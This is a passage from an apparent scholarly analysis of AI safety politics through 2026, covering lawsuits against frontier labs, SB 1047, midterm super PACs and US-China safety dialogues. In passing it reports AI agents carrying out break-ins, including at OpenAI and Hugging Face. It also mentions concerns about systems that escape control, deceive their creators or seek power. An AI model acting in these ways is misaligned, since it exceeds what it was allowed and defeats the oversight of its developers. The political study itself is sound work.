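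The Accord set no deadlines at first. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force responsible for it adopted a charter in mid-October. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the timetable the companies agreed to in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

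All of this remains voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The arrangement could still create paid work for evaluators such as METR. But if the companies choose their own auditors, a demanding evaluator may struggle to find clients.

McAdam did not write about AI, so the table below is a new application of his dimensions:

| Dimension | 2023–2024 | January 2025 to spring 2026 | Summer to December 2026 |
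|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | High for invited experts | Low in the White House, higher in the Senate | Mixed: a voluntary Accord with companies, but a secret review process |
| Elite alignments | Fluid: neither party had a settled position | White House and much of the industry against regulation; Republicans split over state laws | Unstable: some company heads want to slow down, and Democrats win Congress |
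| Elite allies | Senate leaders, White House staff, company heads | Few in the White House; some populist Republicans on state laws | Senator Bernie Sanders, other Democrats, some company heads |
| Repression | Very low | Low for activists, but severe pressure on Anthropic | Low |

The openness ratings are the least satisfactory, because a government can welcome some people and ignore others. Six companies came to the White House for the Accord, but no nonprofit signed it.

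### Taking the companies to court

Opponents of advanced AI could also go to court, where they depended less on the president's sympathy than on having a legal claim. On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to halt the development of advanced AI. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the education fund of Irreplaceable, which had organized the October rallies. Their main concerns were cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, according to Nagle (2026) in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, published on the legal site Just Security.

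The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) adds that the nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and from letting AI direct research into them.

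Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, which is difficult to show for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The nonprofits therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in 2023, in a case a doctors' association brought against a health insurer.

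The complaint also relies on the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The executives did not commit themselves to anything by giving these warnings, but plaintiffs can now use them to argue that the companies knew about the danger.

The suit may fail. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were skeptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. People who oppose a slowdown can also sue. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down.

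State attorneys general have more power than nonprofits and have asked for similar things. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Afterward OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was also dealing with the break-ins by its own AI agents. Eight other states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

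### Did a closed door send people into the street?

Protest against AI grew after 2025, when AI safety's insiders had lost much of their access to the White House. One explanation is that people protest when officials stop listening. Leicht found some support for this among strategists, a few of whom thought that persuading elites had gone as far as it could under a hostile administration. Others wanted a mass movement for reasons that don't depend on who is president. They believed that the public already cared about AI safety, or that it should.

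Closure is worse at explaining who protested and when. PauseAI began in May 2023, when Altman testified and Washington was opening up. London's protests grew from dozens of people to hundreds while Britain still had a government institute studying the loss of control over AI. In the United States, the October 2026 rallies came 21 months after Trump's inauguration. Irreplaceable's founders came from other movements, so they were not among the AI safety insiders whom the new administration shut out.

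Rising alarm fits the American dates better. News of the Hugging Face break-in came in July, and Coxon resigned in September, weeks before the rallies. But Irreplaceable launched in August, so the dates can't separate the effect of alarm from that of a new organization. McAdam would expect both to matter. In his 1982 book on Black protest in the United States, he argued that an opportunity leads to a movement only if people have organizations that can use it and come to believe they can change their situation.

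Fear alone doesn't make people believe they can win. The Senate's vote on state laws and OpenAI's pause in training may have helped convince protesters that they could, but nobody has asked them. On the present evidence, closure probably explains why some insiders began to favor public campaigns, while alarm and organization better explain why people came to the protests.

### A prediction for 2027

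The October rallies may also support Eisinger's theory that protest is most likely when a government is neither fully open nor fully closed, as Washington was at the time. But Eisinger compared many cities, and one government's history is a much weaker test.

Goodwin and Jasper's objection that scholars find opportunities in hindsight also applies to the Accord. It can be read as an opening, because Trump accepted that AI companies needed outside auditors, or as a closure, because he left the companies to police themselves. If nobody had come to the rallies, a scholar could have explained the absence by saying that the opening satisfied people or that the closure discouraged them.

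A prediction avoids this objection only if "open" is defined in advance. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 while Trump remains president. Washington could count as half-open while congressional committees hold hearings on binding rules for advanced AI, and as open only once such rules become law.

If Eisinger's pattern holds over time, American protests should grow faster than British ones while the hearings continue, and slow down after a law passes. If closure is what drives people to protest, American protests should weaken relative to British ones as soon as the hearings begin. If alarm matters most, protests in both countries should rise and fall together after each major incident. Newspaper counts like Eisinger's would be enough to test these predictions if they also included who organized each protest, since a well-funded new group could raise turnout in either country.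 The comparison would also be less useful if Britain changed its AI policy sharply during the year.

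## California's SB 1047 and the organized opposition

Democrats won Congress in November 2026 in an election where AI money was a campaign issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favoring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates.) AI safety had no organized opponent of this kind until 2024, when a California state senator tried to write some of its ideas into law.

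### How a movement gets an opponent

In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg define a countermovement as a movement that makes contrary claims at the same time as the movement it opposes. They expect one to arise when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. Partial success provokes the most opposition, since a complete victory can convince opponents that fighting is pointless.

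Their main example is abortion in the United States. After the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 1973, opponents campaigned in Congress, state legislatures and the streets, and supporters had to follow them there despite having won in court. Each side also copied methods that worked for the other and changed its arguments to answer the other's. Conflicts like this can last for decades in a federal system, because a side that loses in one place can try somewhere else.

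### The case for going faster

Opponents of AI safety had a philosophy before they were organized. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, two pseudonymous writers published the principles of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that plays on effective altruism. One of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They argued that the universe favors forms of life that capture and use more energy, and that people should therefore speed up technological progress. This argument is weak because facts about physics don't establish what people ought to want.

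The investor Marc Andreessen gave accelerationism a much larger audience. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* appeared a week after the 2023 extinction statement. That October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he opposed. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith welcomed the manifesto's "extropian enthusiasm" but disagreed with parts of it. Bostrom also took part in the Extropian movement, so accelerationism and AI safety share some ancestry.

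Accelerationists' most serious argument is that delaying AI would let people die who could have been saved. AI could speed up medicine and prevent car crashes, and Andreessen calls the deaths that a slower pace fails to prevent "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI ended death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, the delay would still be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a million should therefore oppose any pause, while someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% could support several years of delay if they expected researchers to use the time well.

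Accelerationists also defend open models, which anyone can download and modify. Outside researchers can examine them, small companies can build on them cheaply, and no company can take them away. That also means a developer can't recall an open model if it turns out to help people make weapons.

Opponents also worry about concentrated power. Andreessen compares AI regulation to Prohibition, which was supported by both sincere reformers and bootleggers who profited from it. He suspects that executives who ask for AI licenses want protection from smaller competitors. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has a broader concern. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he fears that AI could let a small group rule without needing anyone else's cooperation, and he wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular. Buterin is hard to place on either side because he also donated cryptocurrency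 that brought the Future of Life Institute $665 million.

Andreessen asks about the forecasts of catastrophe, "What is the testable hypothesis?" This was a fair question in 2023, when much of the case for them rested on thought experiments. It has had less force since AI agents carried out break-ins in the summer of 2026, although a break-in is far less severe than extinction.

### What SB 1047 would have required

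Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and protections for employees who reported dangers.

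From the New World, a newsletter opposed to the bill, traces the bill's origins to money. It quotes a critic who says the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, drafted the bill "in all but name". In this account, lawmakers turned to such groups because "they were the only ones who showed up". But the newsletter also quotes the center's lawyer, who said the center founded its lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for help. If the lawyer is right, grants paid for the experts, but they started lobbying because policymakers were interested.

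Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a group of Hollywood actors and directors supported it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, points out that three of the biggest AI companies opposed it, even though critics had called it a scheme by such companies to capture their regulators.

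The opponents' best objection was that the threat of liability might stop developers from releasing open models, since they can't control what strangers do with them. Wiener responded by excluding copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule and making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. In August he also dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

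From the New World accuses supporters of recasting a bill about slowing down AI as one about bioterrorism. Supporters may have changed their emphasis, but the bill's original text already named biological weapons.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it should take account of whether a company used its AI in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him.

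A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
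| Safety plan | Required, with yearly outside audits | Must be public; no audit | Must be public; no audit |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

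SB 53 uses the same computing threshold that Newsom had criticized, so model size probably wasn't his decisive objection. More importantly, SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, while SB 1047 would have held them responsible for whether those plans were good enough. The veto message doesn't show how much the companies' lobbying contributed to his decision.

The sequence fits Meyer and Staggenborg's account of how opponents shape each other. AI safety's supporters asked for less the second time and also tried another state. Their opponents turned to Congress for a law that would override the states. The Senate shortened the proposed ban on state AI laws to five years (The Markup, 2025), but it still failed in July 2025. The following month, some opponents moved to a new venue, the midterm elections.

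### Two networks in the midterms

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a super PAC that wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. It borrowed its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes those methods as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favor regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards but copied the structure, with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

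The writer Molly White tracks both networks' filings with the Federal Election Commission. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of her tracker, shows that the network of that name had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million across 50 races by late November 2026. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, together about 93% of the total. In April the network had announced a figure of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors may account for some of the gap.

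Public First's money is harder to trace. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $23.3 million in spending by October 22 but only $12.9 million in receipts. Six people at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, gave about $3.2 million. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million of what the nonprofit passed to the super PACs must therefore have come from other, unnamed donors. Keeping those donors secret is awkward for a network that campaigns for openness at AI companies.

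Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a New York assemblymember and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. An early ad against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (NPR, via WYSU, 2026). Another ad brought up the $100,000 that Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent to support Bores in 2022.

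The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety, but Leading the Future had not targeted him. It isn't clear that the industry gained a friendlier congressman. Public First spent far more on the race than Leading the Future and still lost. But that comparison omits other spending: *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher.

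After the primaries the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, give results for the races where they did take a side:

| Race | AI money | Result |
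|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Bores. Public First: $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–5.2 million for Darline Graham (R), depending on the count | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
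| Colorado 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

These results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI safety. It was a good year for Democrats, and most Republicans with AI money behind them lost, whichever network it came from. Anger about AI was often about local data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have lost Graham votes. White also cautions that the networks' overall win rates will look better than this, because super PACs like to give to candidates who are certain to win anyway.

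CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that Wiener also won his race, beating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed. In 2024 the critic quoted by From the New World wondered why a man who wanted to represent San Francisco in Congress would alienate the technology industry. Wiener was already well known for his work on housing, so his victory shows only that SB 1047 didn't end his career.

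### Countermovement or industry lobby

Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions for a countermovement were all present by 2024. The AI safety movement had influenced an executive order and a summit, SB 1047 threatened the interests of AI developers and investors, and those opponents had allies in both parties. But ordinary industry lobbying arises under the same conditions, so they can't show whether the opposition to SB 1047 was a countermovement or lobbying. They also don't explain e/acc, which appeared before AI safety had much political success to react against.

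Diani's definition of a movement is more useful here, because it requires a network of people with a shared identity. E/acc meets that definition, at least as an online movement, since its followers put the label in their social media profiles and argued for its ideas without pay. Leading the Future does not, since four people supplied nearly all its money and its staff are political professionals. It has also behaved like a lobby that will accept mild regulation. By July 2026 it said it supported the RAISE Act, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC report posted on Representative Ted Lieu's website. It had just spent $8.2 million against one of the law's authors.

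Andreessen promotes accelerationism as a writer and profits from it as an investor. His beliefs may be sincere, but his donations don't show that, because he would have a financial reason to make them anyway.

Public First does little better on Diani's test. It has more donors than Leading the Future, but many of the known ones work at a single AI company, and it has no mass membership. White told NPR that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The Nation (2026) goes further and treats both networks as corporate lobbies. It notes that Anthropic's side opposed Nida Allam, a North Carolina Democrat who had promised to take on the AI lobby. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Allam's rival, Valerie Foushee.

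The charge that Anthropic wants rules to hold back smaller competitors is weaker, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main burdens on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold that covers Anthropic and exempts most startups. But Anthropic was publishing safety plans before either law passed, so compliance costs it little and may cost some of its large rivals more.

Unlike the other side, Public First is attached to a movement that exists without it, including PauseAI's volunteers. Nobody has held a large march for faster AI. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, seems closer to a movement than either network.

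Many people and companies have ties to both sides. Altman signed the extinction statement, while OpenAI's president became one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict regulation. Employees of OpenAI and Google gave to Public First, according to Axios's *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Musk backed SB 1047, but his company xAI later sued to stop Colorado's AI law. Hendrycks advised xAI and had co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems and might have gained customers from a law requiring audits. He gave up his stake after critics of SB 1047 pointed this out.

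### What opposition money buys

Some donors now fund AI safety in response to its opponents' spending. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave Public First $500,000, told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z [Andreessen Horowitz] PAC motivated me in particular". In June, when Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, its organizers made a similar claim about their donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Fundraisers have an obvious reason to say that opponents motivated their donors, but Meyer and Staggenborg would expect this pattern. Such gifts don't fit the simple version of the ideas-versus-money dispute, in which donors pay and a movement then grows, because here the conflict began first and drew in the donors.

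The conflict also tests the claim that AI safety won early influence because nobody was arguing against it. The outcome partly supports that claim, since the movement's most ambitious bill failed and weaker ones became law once serious opponents appeared. But the legislature did pass SB 1047 after months of opposition from some of the richest companies in the world, although California Democrats rarely vote against one another's bills. A lack of opposition may have helped AI safety get its proposals heard, but it can't explain why some of them survived once opponents arrived.

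The midterms don't show that political spending is ineffective. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In an article reposted by Encode, Brad Carson of Public First told a reporter that he would "welcome another fight like Bores" because the race had drawn attention to AI safety. Carson had just lost a very expensive primary, and Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Leading the Future might also have wanted to frighten other politicians more than to defeat Bores, and election results don't show whether legislators decided against sponsoring AI bills. We would get a better idea of what the network's $37 million bought by comparing the number of sponsors of such bills in 2025 and 2027, in states where it spent heavily and states where it didn't.

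## How AI safety spread across borders

Opponents of state AI laws asked Congress to override them. Campaigners who are losing at home can also look for help abroad. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink explained how they do this through transnational advocacy networks, which are made up of activists, experts and officials in several countries who share values and exchange information.

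### Boomerangs and copies

In Keck and Sikkink's "boomerang pattern", groups whose own government refuses to listen take their case to allies abroad. The allies then get a foreign government or an international body to pressure the government that refused. After Argentina's 1976 coup, for example, relatives of people the military had kidnapped got little help from the courts. Human rights groups took the evidence to Washington, and the US government cut military aid. In 1978 the junta agreed to a visit by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in return for American export credits, and disappearances fell sharply around that time.

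Keck and Sikkink describe four tactics:

- **Information politics** means getting credible facts quickly to people who can act on them.
- **Symbolic politics** means using events, stories or well-known people to make a distant problem vivid.
- **Leverage politics** means persuading someone powerful, such as a foreign lender, to apply pressure that activists can't.
- **Accountability politics** means holding governments or companies to promises they have already made.

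They found that campaigns do best when somebody has suffered bodily harm, the victims are vulnerable, and a short chain of causes leads to whoever is responsible. A chatbot that harms a child fits that description well, unlike a future loss of control over AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 called for AI systems suited to children's ages. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting scheme for AI developers.

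People in one country can also copy a belief, tactic or institution from another without being pressured to, which sociologists call diffusion. Doug McAdam and Dieter Rucht studied how West German student activists of the 1960s borrowed from the American New Left. They argued in 1993 that personal contacts start the process, and that the media can carry it further once the borrowers see themselves as similar to the people they are copying.

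Diffusion and boomerangs can both produce similar campaigns or laws in several countries. A boomerang also requires that a government first resisted its own citizens and then gave way to pressure from abroad.

### Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting with two Chinese scientists, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that FAR, an American research nonprofit now called FAR.AI, organized the meeting with help from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI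 Forum. The forum became independent of FAR.AI in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, and now hosts the dialogues.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* sets out what the scientists asked for and whom they met:

| Meeting | Main proposals | Officials and others who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | An OECD official; held just before the Bletchley summit |
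| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verifying them | Policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
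| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could verify, and AI designed to be safe from the start | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

Some signatories helped run the companies they wanted to restrain. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and an Anthropic researcher signed the next two statements, but none of these signatures bound a company.

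The dialogues seem to have cost little. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The first three meetings were over by 2025, so someone else had paid for those. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, was a partner in Venice, and two Chinese research institutes were partners in Shanghai.

The effects of the statements are harder to identify. Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). But he had co-convened the dialogues, and he did not name a specific rule that the statements had influenced.

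A better candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Five months earlier in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) had urged states to encourage such institutes. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University signed the statement and helped set up the association. This makes influence plausible, but China also had a diplomatic reason to want a body that could deal with the foreign institutes.

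Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties. But private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons.

Washington and Beijing began an official dialogue in September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi Jinping met days later but made no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

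The scientists can't claim much credit for these talks. R. David Edelman, who appears in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), had spent seven years in a separate unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, so that dialogue must have started well before Ditchley Park. The Hugging Face break-in in July had also given both governments an obvious reason to talk. Vincent Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials gave another reason, which was that the talks could teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

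### The network of safety institutes

In May 2024, when the British and American institutes were only six months old, ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The American government convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. The network's members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

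Taxpayers paid for most of this international expansion. Canada, for example, promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. Private donors had helped earlier by funding evaluators such as METR.

The institutes are a clear case of diffusion. Australia joined the network a year before it announced its own institute, which suggests that it wanted to be a member before it had decided what the institute would do. Governments also copied the later move away from the word "safety". After Britain and the United States dropped it from their institutes' names, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The summits' names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

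The network has produced common testing methods but no binding rules. Its members ran joint tests, including in languages other than English, to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. The American center had voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers by May 2026. But Tanner and colleagues point out that Trump's June order on advanced models gave the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies, and only a consultative role to the center's parent body.

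China was not a founding member, but Singapore was, and it has tried to work with both China and the West. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025) came out of a conference Singapore held in 2025, and its 88 authors include Chinese and Western scientists. They agreed on research priorities, which is much easier than agreeing on prohibitions.

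### PauseAI abroad

PauseAI was international almost from the start. Its Dutch founder held its first protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels in May 2023. A year later, just before the Seoul summit, supporters protested in 13 countries. Volunteers start the national groups and adopt PauseAI's name and central demand, so it too spread by diffusion. It had very little money, mostly from individuals and the Future of Life Institute.

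PauseAI has also petitioned the European Union. Any EU resident can petition the European Parliament, whose petitions committee can ask the European Commission to respond but can't make it propose a law. Even a European Citizens' Initiative, which needs a million signatures, only obliges the Commission to reply.

The petitions have not produced a pause. In 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, although those rules mostly concern areas such as hiring and credit. AI safety has had more influence in Brussels through experts. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most advanced models are expected to assess the risk of losing control of them.

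PauseAI's best example of accountability politics comes from Britain. At the Seoul summit, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they tested their models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organized by PauseAI accusing Google DeepMind of breaking this promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The letter put foreign pressure on an American-owned company, but not on a government.

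### Was there a boomerang?

No clear boomerang has turned up in any of the three channels. One was most likely in the United States, where AI safety's advocates lost much of their access to the White House in 2025. Britain would have been their natural ally abroad, but it moved closer to Washington. In February 2025 both countries refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. When the Trump administration became more interested in dangerous models in 2026, the break-ins and the AI companies' own warnings were more obvious causes than foreign pressure.

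Foreign pressure may have worked better for AI safety's opponents than for its supporters. The Trump administration and American companies had objected to Europe's AI rules before the EU postponed some of them. But many European companies also wanted a delay, so the EU might have postponed them without pressure from Washington.

The lack of leverage probably explains why there was no boomerang. The United States could withhold credit that Argentina's generals wanted, but few governments have anything comparable to withhold from the United States on AI. A UN scientific panel, as summarized by Tanner and colleagues, found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

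### Whose agenda is it?

If British and American elites exported AI safety, their organizations should have started each channel and brought other countries in later. This is largely true of the institutes and partly true of the dialogues, since an American nonprofit organized the first dialogue and an American foundation later helped with funding. Some of the same people also promote AI safety in different countries. Russell, who convened the first dialogue, spoke at a meeting with policymakers in New Delhi in February 2026, as Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) recounts.

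Chinese scientists helped lead the dialogues from the beginning. Yao had taught at Stanford and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua, and he belongs to the same profession as Bengio and Russell. According to McAdam and Rucht, people like this are the most likely to share ideas across a border. It would be condescending to assume that the Chinese scientists merely accepted a Western idea.

Chinese officials have been more suspicious, mainly of American motives. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that called for slowing AI development worldwide while keeping restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A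 Chinese official could take the danger seriously and still reject a plan that would keep China behind.

Others in China saw room for cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said that week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that an alert system wouldn't require trust, only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the competition itself would change much, and noted that the proposal didn't involve the companies.

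Poorer countries often put capacity-building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and access to AI, ahead of safety. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments included rich ones, so the ranking doesn't measure opinion in the Global South alone. But it suggests that activists and researchers don't speak for governments that have few AI chips. Such a country would lose little from a ban on superintelligence but would still need computers and trained engineers.

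The United States and China are competing for these governments' support with initiatives that are not mainly about preventing a catastrophe. That June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement that favored AI-led growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and wants to base in Shanghai.

### Middle powers and Manchester

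Some campaigners now hope that countries other than the United States and China can act together. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced one such effort, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, from Washington on September 15. The coalition has members on four continents, including AI Safety Asia and an Oxford research group, and one of its five programs is for cooperation among these "middle powers". Its founders include the businessman Frank McCourt, who also founded Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

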